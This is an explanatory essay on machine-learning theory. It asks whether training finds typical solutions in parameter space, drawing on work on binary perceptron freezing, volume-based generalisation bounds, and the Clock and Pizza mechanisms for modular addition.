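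Guess and check soon becomes impractical as training examples or classes are added. Assigning labels at random would take about four billion tries to get 32 yes-or-no examples right, and 10³² tries with ten possible labels. Guessing networks takes fewer tries because they are biased towards simple functions, but Peleg and Hein still had to stop at 32 training examples and two classes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, avoided guessing by borrowing methods from molecular simulation. They treated each parameter as the position of an atom and the loss as energy, then estimated the Boltzmann entropy (the logarithm of the parameter-space volume) for every combination of training loss and test performance. They confined each parameter to a fixed range to keep the volume finite. At a given training loss, the test performance with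 the highest entropy is that of a typical network.

Typical networks matched or beat those that SGD found in all four kinds of task: separating two spirals of coloured points, predicting house prices, recognising digits and predicting a property of polymers from their chemical formulas. So in most of these experiments, SGD generalised slightly worse than a random choice among equally good solutions would have. The typical networks' advantage shrank as networks got wider. In another spiral task, it disappeared at a width of 1,000 units, in a network with more than a million parameters.

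### A random walk that counts networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict. They tested this on networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so "volume" is the number of networks. The smallest had 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible networks. They wanted to find how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.

An ordinary random walk would hardly ever leave the enormous majority of networks that perform at chance. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count states of different energies, pushes the walk away from places it has already visited. The computer sorts networks into cells by training and test accuracy and keeps an estimate g of the number of networks in each cell, initially 1 everywhere. At every step it proposes flipping a few weights and accepts the change with probability

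min(1, g(current cell)/g(proposed cell)).

It then multiplies g for the walk's current cell by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.72. At first the walk visits cells with many networks more often, so their g rises until the penalty for entering them balances their size. Once the walk visits all cells about equally often, the computer replaces f with its square root, resets its tally of visits and continues. When f is almost exactly 1, g is proportional to the number of networks in each cell. In the earlier box of four molecules, the walk would spend as long on the single microstate with all four on the left as on the six with two on each side combined.

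To save time, Pakman and colleagues examined only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point band around the peak. They split the band into overlapping sections, each with its own walker, and let walkers swap places. The larger runs still took 11 to 27 days.

They studied three network designs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, giving six cases for each amount of training data. They compared the most common test accuracy among all networks with no training errors with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent, using either small batches (SGD) or all the examples at every step (full-batch). In the table, the accuracies are for the smallest network on MNIST, and the last two columns show how many percentage points higher the trained networks scored across the six cases.

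| Training examples | Typical random solution | SGD | Full-batch | SGD lead, all cases | Full-batch lead, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 16.7 to 27.4 | 21.2 to 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 6.1 to 14.9 | 8.3 to 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% | 6.7 to 11.7 | 5.4 to 13.5 |

In every case, the lead was smaller with 600 examples than with 30. The test accuracies of random solutions also clustered more tightly around one value as the data increased. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent contributes most when data are scarce, and that the volume of solutions matters more as data accumulate. On this view, Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for gradient descent because they used so few examples, and the molecular simulations showed none because they used more.

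The trend is less clear beyond 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, SGD's lead grew in three of the six cases, but only by about a point, which is within the variation between runs. Full-batch descent's lead grew in one case, from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

Percentage points may also exaggerate the convergence, because a gap between two accuracies has to shrink as both approach 100%. On MNIST, typical random solutions made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by full-batch descent with 30 examples, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. But on Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell in all three designs.

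The amount of data cannot fully explain the earlier conflict either. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical solutions with training sets of only 40 points and 250 digits, but training still did much better in Pakman and colleagues' tests, which covered similar sizes. The networks differed greatly, though. The earlier digit network had 362 continuous parameters, and the later ones had at least 75,958 binary weights. Width might therefore matter as much as data, as Peleg and Hein's results and the molecular simulations both suggest. However, doubling the width of one layer in the binary networks slightly improved the typical random solution in five of six comparisons.

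### Wide, deep and spare

Mathematicians can settle the question for some simplified networks. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, in which a network multiplies its weight matrices together to produce a grid of numbers, in some versions with an activation function between them. The task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. Reconstruction is possible because the hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that its rows are all combinations of the same few rows. Their experiments used 15 measurements of a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Since the matrix has 25 entries, infinitely many other matrices fit the data equally well.

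Guess and check provably fails when the network is very wide. As width grows, the chance that a random solution generalises approaches the chance for a random network that has seen no data. This holds for activation functions that satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh. Each entry of the output adds up contributions from many units, so in a very wide network the entries behave like independent random numbers. Fitting some combinations of them therefore gives no information about the others.

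An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent on the same task recovers the hidden matrix with high probability if the network has two layers and no activation function, the measurements are suitable and the starting weights are very small. Here, training reaches a kind of solution that makes up a tiny part of the volume. The comparison with guess and check isn't perfectly even, because the theorem requires starting weights much smaller than the weights guess and check used. The proof that guess and check fails also assumes a fixed tolerance on the training loss, so guess and check might succeed with a stricter tolerance.

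Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a hidden matrix of rank one and a network without activation functions, the chance that a random solution generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Multiplying many random matrices gives a result very close to rank one, so nearly all of a deep network's parameter space has the right structure. The proof rescales the weights to keep the size of the product constant. In the experiments, random solutions generalised better as depth increased and worse as width increased, while gradient descent did well throughout, except with one activation function that the proofs don't cover.

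A proof from October 2026 covers more realistic networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider ReLU networks of width W and depth D whose weights can take any value between −M and M. They choose one uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data, which they describe as the "dumbest possible" learning rule. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the random choice also generalises, with an error of at most roughly

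wdWD/n

for n training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proof compares the volumes of good and bad solutions. It constructs many good ones by placing the small network inside the large one and giving the spare units strongly negative biases, so that they output zero for every input. The weights leading out of these units multiply only zero, so they can take any value in the allowed range. The small network's own weights can also vary slightly without much effect on the output. The resulting solutions all fit the data and together fill a share v of parameter space.

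Now take a bad network, one that is wrong on at least a fraction t of possible inputs. The chance that it passes n independent examples is at most (1 − t)^n, which is less than e^(−tn). On average, then, bad networks that fit the data fill at most e^(−tn) of parameter space, and the chance that a random solution is bad is at most about

e^(−tn)/v.

Suppose v is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and an error rate of 5% counts as bad. With 46,000 examples the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, but with 46,200 it is below one in a thousand. Even a tiny share of parameter space is enough for a useful bound, because each new example removes another 5% of the remaining bad networks.

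The number of examples required grows with −ln v, which depends only on the constrained weights and is roughly proportional to wWD. A network 1,000 units wide (W) and ten layers deep (D) has about nine million weights, but if a network ten units wide (w) explains the data, wWD is 100,000. Madhow and Wang extend the argument to data with some wrong labels. Earlier proofs of this kind required weights from a finite list of values or imposed other restrictions, such as very shallow networks.

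This result doesn't contradict the failure of wide networks in matrix factorisation. The bound gets weaker as W grows, so it gives no guarantee for a fixed amount of data and unlimited width. The argument also relies on ReLU units that can output zero for every input, which a tanh unit can do only if its weights and bias are all zero. The result shows that a network's design can be enough for good generalisation, whatever the training algorithm. The proof doesn't address whether gradient descent selects solutions in a similar way.

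### Small regions that generalise better

If training favours large regions and large regions generalise well, it is unclear why more data should help. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) investigated this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then compared the volumes around the trained networks, using the loss on the same small dataset for all of them. They estimated each volume by moving away from the network in 500 random directions until the loss crossed a threshold, a method that Scherlis and Belrose had already improved on.

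A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a possible solution to the 60-image task. Its test accuracy is about 98%, against 68% for networks trained on 60 images, but the region around it in parameter space is far smaller. Training on 60 images never finds it, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Its higher accuracy contradicts the related idea that networks in larger, flatter regions always generalise better.

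Adding training data shrinks nearly every region. The regions that training favoured on the small dataset shrink fastest, because their networks make mistakes on the new examples. A region that was relatively small can then become the largest one left. For MNIST, the largest distance a network could move within the threshold fell roughly in proportion to N^(−0.18), where N is the number of training examples. A thousand times as much data therefore multiplies this distance by about 0.29, and the volume by about 0.29 raised to the power of the number of parameters.

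Small regions that generalise well are rare exceptions among many that generalise poorly, and data single them out. Adding even about 3% wrongly labelled examples usually produced networks with much smaller regions and poor generalisation. With the amount of data fixed, a training method that seeks flat regions found larger ones and slightly improved accuracy.

On two other tasks, training did not always find the largest region. The tasks were modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock, and separating points on a "Swiss roll" spiral. With enough data, the networks that training found sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues reply that total volume is what matters, and that many small regions may together have more volume than a few large ones. They also note that the differences were about as large as the variation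 between random seeds.

Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Total volume is the number of regions of a given kind multiplied by their average volume, and measuring individual regions gives only the average. A small region can count against the hypothesis only if researchers also know how many similar regions exist.

Networks trained on modular arithmetic can show "grokking", where they fit the training data early but become accurate on new data only much later. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, test accuracy rose sharply and the volume around the network shrank steadily. They consider this consistent with the volume hypothesis, since training found the larger region first. However, volume alone doesn't explain why the network then moved to a smaller one.

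### Accuracy is not mechanism

Nearly all these experiments compare accuracy on new data or the volume around a network, and neither measure shows how the network works. Suppose that two mechanisms, such as those of the XOR networks A and B, give the same accuracy on every test in use. B could fill 90% of the volume of solutions while training produced A 90% of the time, and the accuracies would still match perfectly. If training samples solutions by volume, the accuracies must match, but a match is far from enough to show that training samples this way.

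A difference in scores is more informative than a match. When typical random solutions score 75.0% and trained networks 88.5%, the two groups must usually compute different functions, so training is selecting for something other than volume. The gap doesn't show how the networks differ internally, though. The million SGD runs come closer to comparing solutions because they compare complete sets of answers, but two networks can give the same answers on 100 images and differ on others.

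Grokking is the only case here with independent evidence about mechanisms. Fan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks learning modular arithmetic first memorised the examples, then formed circuits that exploit the way the numbers wrap around, and finally discarded what they had memorised. If the same happened in Fan and colleagues' networks, ranking solutions by the volume around them would have predicted the memorising network, but prolonged training produced the one that uses these circuits.

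A direct test would apply the same interpretability methods to random solutions and trained networks, and compare how often each mechanism appears. For binary weights, the Wang–Landau walk could supply the random solutions, because it passes through networks with no training errors. For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the starting points that lead to a given final behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour. The two samples might have little in common, because in the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights are +1 or −1, nearly all solutions appear to be ones that practical algorithms never reach.

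## Can almost all solutions be ones that algorithms never find?

The binary perceptron is simple enough for mathematicians to compare the solutions that exist with the solutions that algorithms find. This single neuron has n weights, each +1 or −1, and answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its n inputs is positive. The task is to memorise m examples, each made of n random numbers from a bell curve and a random yes-or-no label. Reversing the signs of the inputs turns a "no" example into a "yes" example, so every example becomes the same kind of constraint on the list of weights σ:

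g_a · σ ≥ κ√n, for a = 1, …, m.

Here g_a · σ is the weighted sum for example a, and κ is the margin, which is zero unless stated otherwise. A solution is a weight setting that satisfies all m constraints. The constraint density, α = m/n, is the number of constraints per weight.

There are only 2^n settings, so the raw count Ω is a whole number and needs no reference measure. It includes no symmetric copies, because a single neuron has no hidden units to swap. Each constraint rules out half of the settings on average, so the average number of solutions is 2^((1−α)n). This average stays above 1 until α reaches 1, but solutions usually disappear sooner. With 10,000 weights and α = 0.9, the average is about 10^301 because a few exceptional sets of examples have enormous numbers of solutions, while almost every other set has none.

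Solutions run out at a density of about 0.833, the capacity of the perceptron (this model is also called the Ising perceptron). Krauth and Mézard predicted this value in 1989 with methods from statistical physics. Ding and Sun's *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) showed that solutions exist below this density, and Huang's *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) showed that none exist above it. Both proofs assumed numerical conditions, which Shmalo's *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) verified by computer.

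### Almost every solution is isolated

The Hamming distance between two settings is the number of weights we must flip to turn one into the other. In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (October 2026), Gong and Li proved that nearly all solutions are far from every other solution, whatever the density. For each α there are positive constants c and δ such that, for large n and with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√n), all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within δn flips. If c were 1, the exceptions in a network with a million weights would be about one solution in 10^434.

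Physicists had long predicted this property, known as strong freezing. Earlier proofs covered only symmetric models such as the symmetric binary perceptron, in which each weighted sum must lie between −κ√n and κ√n.

To see why solutions are isolated, take a setting that satisfies all the constraints and flip k of its weights. Let θ be the angle between the old and new lists of weights, so that cos θ = 1 − 2k/n. A random constraint that accepts the old setting rejects the new one with probability θ/π, which is about (2/π)√(k/n) when k is much smaller than n. The chance that the new setting passes all αn constraints is therefore about

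e^(−(2α/π)√(nk)).

With a million weights and α = 0.5, flipping one weight violates about 318 of the half-million constraints on average, and the chance that it violates none is about e^(−318). There are a million weights to flip (about e^14), so the expected number of single flips that violate no constraint is about e^(−304).

The number of possible combinations grows with the number of flips, k, but is at most (en/k)^k. Per flipped weight, this adds 1 + ln(n/k) to the exponent, while the constraints subtract (2α/π)√(n/k). The square root grows faster than the logarithm, so the subtracted term is larger when k is a small enough fraction of n. This is why the isolation distance is proportional to n. Every flip in the perceptron affects every constraint, whereas in problems such as colouring the points of a network, each variable appears in only a few constraints and solutions become frozen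 only above a certain density.

This calculation starts from a fixed setting and then draws constraints that it satisfies. Strong freezing is about a typical solution to typical constraints, which is harder to analyse. Picking one of the Ω solutions at random gives each a probability of 1/Ω, and Ω depends on the constraints. Gong and Li's proof uses the fact that a constraint can only remove solutions. Adding one can raise 1/Ω but can only reduce the chance that a second, nearby setting is also a solution, so the two quantities are negatively correlated. To make this precise, they let the number of constraints vary randomly. With a million weights and α = 0.5, their bound implies that, on average, fewer than one solution in 10^59 has another solution within 250 flips.

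### The crowded exceptions

Several simple algorithms succeed in a landscape of isolated solutions, where search should fail because nothing nearby shows which way a solution lies. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, proposed an explanation from statistical physics. They noted that four fast heuristics could solve the perceptron up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75, in time almost proportional to the size of the problem. They also took random walks from solutions that these algorithms had found, moving only between neighbouring solutions. The walks travelled distances proportional to n, which would be impossible from an isolated solution.

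The standard calculation counts each solution once, so isolated solutions dominate it. Baldassi and colleagues instead gave each solution σ a weight of

N(σ, d)^y,

where N(σ, d) is the number of other solutions at a fraction d of the maximum distance. If y is zero, every solution counts equally. As y increases, the sum gives more and more weight to solutions in crowded regions. This revealed regions so dense that nearly every setting close to their centre is a solution. They appeared at every density below capacity, but above about 0.77 the calculation changed character, which the researchers interpreted as the dense regions breaking away from a larger connected structure and becoming hard to find.

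These calculations used the replica method, which physicists trust but mathematicians don't accept as a proof. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) took a step towards a proof. It showed, apart from one step checked numerically, that exponentially many pairs of nearby solutions exist in the symmetric version at low density. Such pairs are necessary for a dense region but don't prove that one exists.

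Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) then proved in *Binary perceptron* that a large cluster exists at low densities. They define a cluster as a set of solutions connected by flipping one weight at a time. For any ε > 0, if the density is low enough, there is almost certainly a cluster containing two solutions that differ in at least a fraction 1 − ε of their weights. An algorithm that takes about n² steps finds solutions in this cluster. It first sets most of the weights arbitrarily and divides the rest into blocks. For each block, it selects the least satisfied constraints and gives each weight the sign that helps satisfy most of them. Later blocks are smaller and use fewer constraints.

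The arbitrary choices at the start also help explain why the cluster is so wide. Flipping one of these weights and running the algorithm again gives another solution, and Abbe and colleagues show how to fill in a path between the two. Repeating this leads almost all the way across the space of settings. Each member of the cluster has a neighbouring solution one flip away, so strong freezing implies that the cluster makes up at most a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions.

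Solutions with many others nearby often satisfy their constraints by a large margin. Suppose that every weighted sum in a perceptron with a million weights exceeds zero by at least 100. Flipping one weight changes a sum by twice the size of one input, which is almost never more than 15, so every single flip gives another solution. Abbe and colleagues proved that almost all solutions that meet a stricter margin belong to wide clusters of solutions at the original margin. For the symmetric version at low density, *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) reports exponentially many solutions around each typical high-margin one, under an assumption about how much the count varies.

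### Why algorithms miss the isolated solutions

The existence of crowded solutions doesn't prove that algorithms avoid the isolated ones. Two results from 2026 address this for different classes of algorithm.

The first concerns stable algorithms. An algorithm is stable if a slight random change to all the examples almost always changes only a vanishing fraction of its output weights. A solution is isolated if there is no other solution within some fixed fraction of n flips. Gong, Huang and colleagues proved in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) that, when n is large, no stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability above about 0.842.

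Suppose that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability p. Change the examples slightly and run it again. The second output is close to the first, so if both runs succeed, a small region around the first output contains exactly one solution to the new constraints. Isolated solutions satisfy at least one constraint only barely, so after the change no single setting in the region is a solution with a probability much above one half. We can therefore divide the region into two parts that each have a fair chance of containing a solution. Nearby settings tend to pass or fail the same constraints, so a solution in one part makes a solution in the other more likely, if anything. The chance that both parts contain one is at least 2p²/9. But it can be at most 1 − p, because the region contains exactly one solution with a probability of at least p. This gives

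2p²/9 ≤ 1 − p, and so p ≤ (3√17 − 9)/4 ≈ 0.842.

Gong and colleagues also proved that if a stable algorithm solves the perceptron with a probability approaching 1, its chance of returning an isolated solution approaches zero. The 84% limit therefore matters only for algorithms that often fail. Running such an algorithm many times wouldn't easily help, because there is no obvious efficient way to check that a solution is isolated.

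Li and Schoenbach proved in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (November 2026) that online algorithms return isolated solutions with vanishing probability at every density. In the paper's unusual sense of "online", the algorithm sees the first input of every example and permanently fixes the first weight, then sees the second input of every example and fixes the second weight, and so on. It can remember everything it has seen and take unlimited time over each decision.

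Their proof concerns the last few weights. Once fewer weights remain than the isolation distance, at most one way of setting them can give an isolated solution, so the algorithm has to get every remaining sign right. Because the remaining inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, Li and Schoenbach can show that, from some point on, a successful algorithm must almost always make the same choices as one that applies a single fixed rule to all the remaining weights. If those choices give the only solution, flipping any one of them must violate a constraint. All the weighted sums must then clear their thresholds, at least one of them only barely. The sums behave like draws from a bell curve, and the chance of this goes to zero.

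The table shows how far the guarantees for algorithms fall short of capacity. The algorithms in the first two rows date from 1998 and 2025, and the online algorithm is by Jo and Lee (2026).

| Density | What happens at zero margin |
|---|---|
| below 0.005 | The first majority algorithm provably succeeds |
| up to 0.1 | An algorithm based on balancing sums provably succeeds |
| below 0.327 | An online algorithm provably succeeds |
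| above 0.367 | No online algorithm can succeed reliably |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | The best heuristics reach their limits in simulations |
| 0.833 | Solutions run out |

Mathematicians have proved that the algorithm in the first row is stable. Gong and colleagues expect several others to be stable, including the one in the second row, but haven't proved it. The evidence that the heuristics find crowded solutions is still numerical.

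The theorems also don't rule out finding an isolated solution by brute force. A computer could list all the solutions and pick one at random, or guess settings until one worked, and would almost always find an isolated solution. Both methods take exponentially long. Gong and colleagues' results cover a broad class of polynomial formulas. A standard conjecture about such formulas suggests that any method that tolerates small changes in the data needs nearly exponential time to find isolated solutions reliably.

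### Nearly all solutions, but not the ones we get

Almost all solutions, by count, have no other solution nearby, but almost all of those that a reliable stable algorithm finds have others nearby. A researcher who generalized from a uniform sample of solutions would therefore be wrong about the surroundings of nearly every perceptron trained by such an algorithm.

As with symmetric copies, the ratio of the Gibbs entropy to the Boltzmann entropy can mislead here. If an algorithm returns only solutions that are not isolated, it can reach at most Ωe^(−c√n) of them, and so

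S_G ≤ ln Ω − c√n.

With c = 1 and a million weights, the gap is at least 1,000. If S_B were 300,000, S_G could still be 99.7% of S_B, even though the algorithm never returned the kind of solution that makes up nearly all of Ω. The gap is larger for algorithms that find only the very dense regions. Gong and Li show that solutions with exponentially many others nearby make up an exponentially small share of the total, so for these algorithms the gap grows in proportion to n.

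The wide cluster that algorithms find contains an enormous number of solutions, while each isolated solution is a region of size one. The isolated solutions still outnumber those in the cluster.

Baldassi and colleagues also studied perceptrons that learn from the answers of a "teacher" perceptron instead of from random labels. Typical solutions were again isolated, as was the teacher, but the solutions that a heuristic found made fewer errors on new inputs than typical ones. These results rest on physics calculations and simulations, and the theorems on isolated solutions don't cover this case.

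### From one neuron to trained networks

Strong freezing depends on discrete weights. If the weights could be any real numbers, the solutions at zero margin would form a single convex region, so a straight line between any two solutions would pass only through solutions, and none would be isolated. Gong and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for models with continuous weights, where an "isolated solution" would have to mean a small cluster far from all the others. The physics calculations in *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) give much the same picture for weights with a few discrete values as for binary weights.

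Some evidence comes from networks with more than one neuron. Baldassi and colleagues trained multilayer networks with binary weights on handwritten digits, and random walks again showed that the algorithm had found a large, dense cluster. With about ten million weights, the networks misclassified as few as 1.25% of new digits. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) supports the same explanation for a wide range of perceptron models. It describes the rare dense clusters as trees of solutions that branch repeatedly, so the distance between two solutions depends on where their branches separated. Neither result shows that most solutions of a modern network are isolated.

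It is also unclear whether the theorems apply to gradient descent. Gradient descent isn't an online algorithm in Li and Schoenbach's sense, because it revises every weight repeatedly, but it might be stable. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) explains that many proofs of this kind cover algorithms whose output is a Lipschitz function of the data, meaning that a change in the data changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A few small steps on a smooth loss meet this condition, but a long run with a large learning rate may not, since small differences can grow at every step.

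Finally, isolation describes where a solution lies in weight space, not how it works. Every binary perceptron, isolated or not, adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Two solutions that differ in 250 of a million weights disagree on about 1% of new random inputs, but they follow the same procedure. In a larger network, an isolated solution and a crowded one might use different mechanisms, but we couldn't tell from their distance to other solutions.

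## How often do separately trained networks arrive at the same mechanism?

Researchers can find out which mechanisms training produces by training many networks on one task and examining each one. If a mechanism appears in 70 of 100 runs, its training probability is about 0.7. This method avoids measuring volumes or basins, but it requires a rule for when two networks have the same mechanism, and researchers who study the same networks disagree about that rule.

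### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. For *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add pairs of numbers modulo 59. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and discarded any network that made mistakes on the rest. They found two main algorithms in the remaining networks.

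Both algorithms first place each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle the point moves when a increases by 1.

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

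It then gives each possible answer c the score

Q_Clock = cos w(a + b − c),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and attention makes this possible.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which thin slice of the circle the midpoint is in. It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle. Multiplication is unnecessary, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The score is

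Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which is at 15° and about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, and doubles its angle to get 30°. But 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. With 59 numbers on the circle instead of 12, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close. Pizza networks use several circles with different frequencies to compensate. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a Pizza network's circles, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

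Pizza and Clock networks can be told apart because only the Pizza's score has the extra factor, which makes the score of the correct answer depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues measure this with "distance irrelevance", which runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.17 in their example Pizza and 0.85 in their example Clock. They also measure gradient symmetry, which is how similarly small changes to the two inputs affect the scores. It was 99% for the Pizza and 33% for the Clock.

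### The same task with different probabilities

To find out what determines the algorithm, the team varied an "attention rate" from 0, where the network always attends equally to both numbers, to 1, where it uses ordinary, learned attention. Networks mostly learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved to higher rates. At a width of 1,024, eight times the usual size, a network learned the Pizza even at a rate of 1, though only after several tries.

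A Clock can therefore be rare or dominant with the same task and data, so its training probability p_i means little unless we specify the architecture. The length of training may matter too, since in one network with full attention, a pattern like the Pizza's appeared early in training and then faded.

The two algorithms also leave out many networks. Only 34.31% of the trained one-layer transformers represented numbers as points on circles cleanly enough for the team to classify them. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. The team does not give the number of runs behind these figures, and each figure averages over many architectures because the attention rate was chosen randomly for each run.

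Some of the classified networks were also hard to assign to one algorithm, because a network can use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another. Zhong and colleagues describe a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of a Pizza but set the boundary between the two algorithms at 0.6, so the classification of a network that scores 0.5 depends on which number we use.

### One mechanism or 118,755

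Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a trained network, each frequency acts as one remainder. Its neurons respond to a group of possible answers, and the correct answer is the one common to all the groups. The match with the theorem is only approximate, because a frequency need not divide the modulus. By a rough calculation, for a modulus n, about ln n randomly chosen frequencies (about 4.1 for n = 59) give the correct answer a clear lead at least half the time.

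McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two computer programs that search a network of points in the same order but store their lists differently. At that level of description, every neural network they studied has the same mechanism.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They looked at all the neurons that share a frequency and asked what shape their combined activity traces out over all pairs of inputs. Most first-layer neurons respond approximately as

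cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are phase shifts. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the combined activity forms a flat disc, the same shape as the Pizza's midpoints. If they are unrelated, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Transformers with full attention, which were supposed to be Clocks, produced the disc. Even in the example of a Clock that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.

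The team then compared 703 trained networks (703 of each architecture according to the appendix, although the main text reads as if this were the total). They recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. On this measure, the distance between transformers with and without learned attention was less than a fifth of their distance from networks that receive the two numbers side by side, which form a torus. But on gradient symmetry, one of the original tests, it was more than half.

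This is good evidence that the first layer of a supposed Clock looks much like that of a Pizza, but weaker evidence that the two networks compute in the same way throughout. The proof that only discs and tori can occur assumes that neurons respond as in the formula above, an assumption that already excludes multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that in networks with full attention, a few first-layer neurons respond partly to the sum a + b, as the Clock would require. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak form of multiplication.

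We can also divide the networks more finely, by the frequencies they use. McCracken and colleagues recorded the frequencies in simpler networks without attention, using 100,000 random seeds. With moduli of 89 and 91, every frequency appeared about equally often, in roughly 10,000 runs each.

For a modulus of 89, symmetry alone predicts this even spread. If we relabel every number x as, say, 2x, all the sums remain correct, and the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every label. Relabelling therefore turns a network with one frequency into an equally probable network with another. Because 89 is prime, relabelling can turn any frequency into any other. For 91, which is 7 × 13, it can only turn a frequency into one that has the same greatest common factor with 91, so the even spread there is evidence about training. With a modulus of 66, networks were more likely to use frequencies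 that share a factor with 66. Frequencies are also not independent. With a modulus of 91, a network that used frequency 7 was less likely to use 14.

A modulus of 59 gives 29 different frequencies. The table shows how many mechanisms we could distinguish among networks that use five of these frequencies.

| Two networks have the same mechanism if they share | Possible mechanisms |
|---|---|
| the abstract algorithm | 1 |
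| the way of combining the inputs (Clock or Pizza) | 2 |
| the set of frequencies, treating relabelled sets as the same | 4,095 |
| the exact set of frequencies | 118,755 |

In the first row, the Boltzmann and Gibbs entropies are both zero. In the last row, the Boltzmann entropy is ln 118,755 ≈ 11.7. The Gibbs entropy there is at least ln 29 ≈ 3.4, because each set of frequencies has 29 equally probable relabelled versions. Like the symmetric copies made by swapping hidden units, these versions don't affect the gap between the two entropies.

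The right row depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The first row is enough to predict whether a network has memorised its training examples. To predict which pairs of numbers a damaged network will get wrong, a researcher needs to know the network's frequencies and whether its scores depend on a − b.

### Recurrent networks that measure time

Modular addition has one compact mathematical structure, which may limit how much its solutions can differ. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own activity back in at each step, provide a different kind of test. Neuroscientists train them on tasks designed for animals to get ideas about how brains might work, which is risky if another random seed would have led to a different idea. Jarne and Laje (2019) reported in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks* that such networks can solve the same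 task with different internal dynamics.

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first trained a two-neuron network, from 10,000 random starts, to move from one state of activity to another in a fixed time. Some of the resulting networks settled near the target state, some circled past it repeatedly, and others passed through it once before their activity died away. Some solutions lay on a continuous surface in parameter space, while others formed separate regions.

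They then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 hidden units each, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks followed one path of activity during the first interval and a different path during the second. Others used the same path for both, in effect counting down from the longest interval in training, and the second pulse moved their activity back to an earlier point on the path. If the second pulse comes too late, these networks produce their output before it arrives. Testing on the training intervals would not reveal this failure, because both kinds of network perform well on them.

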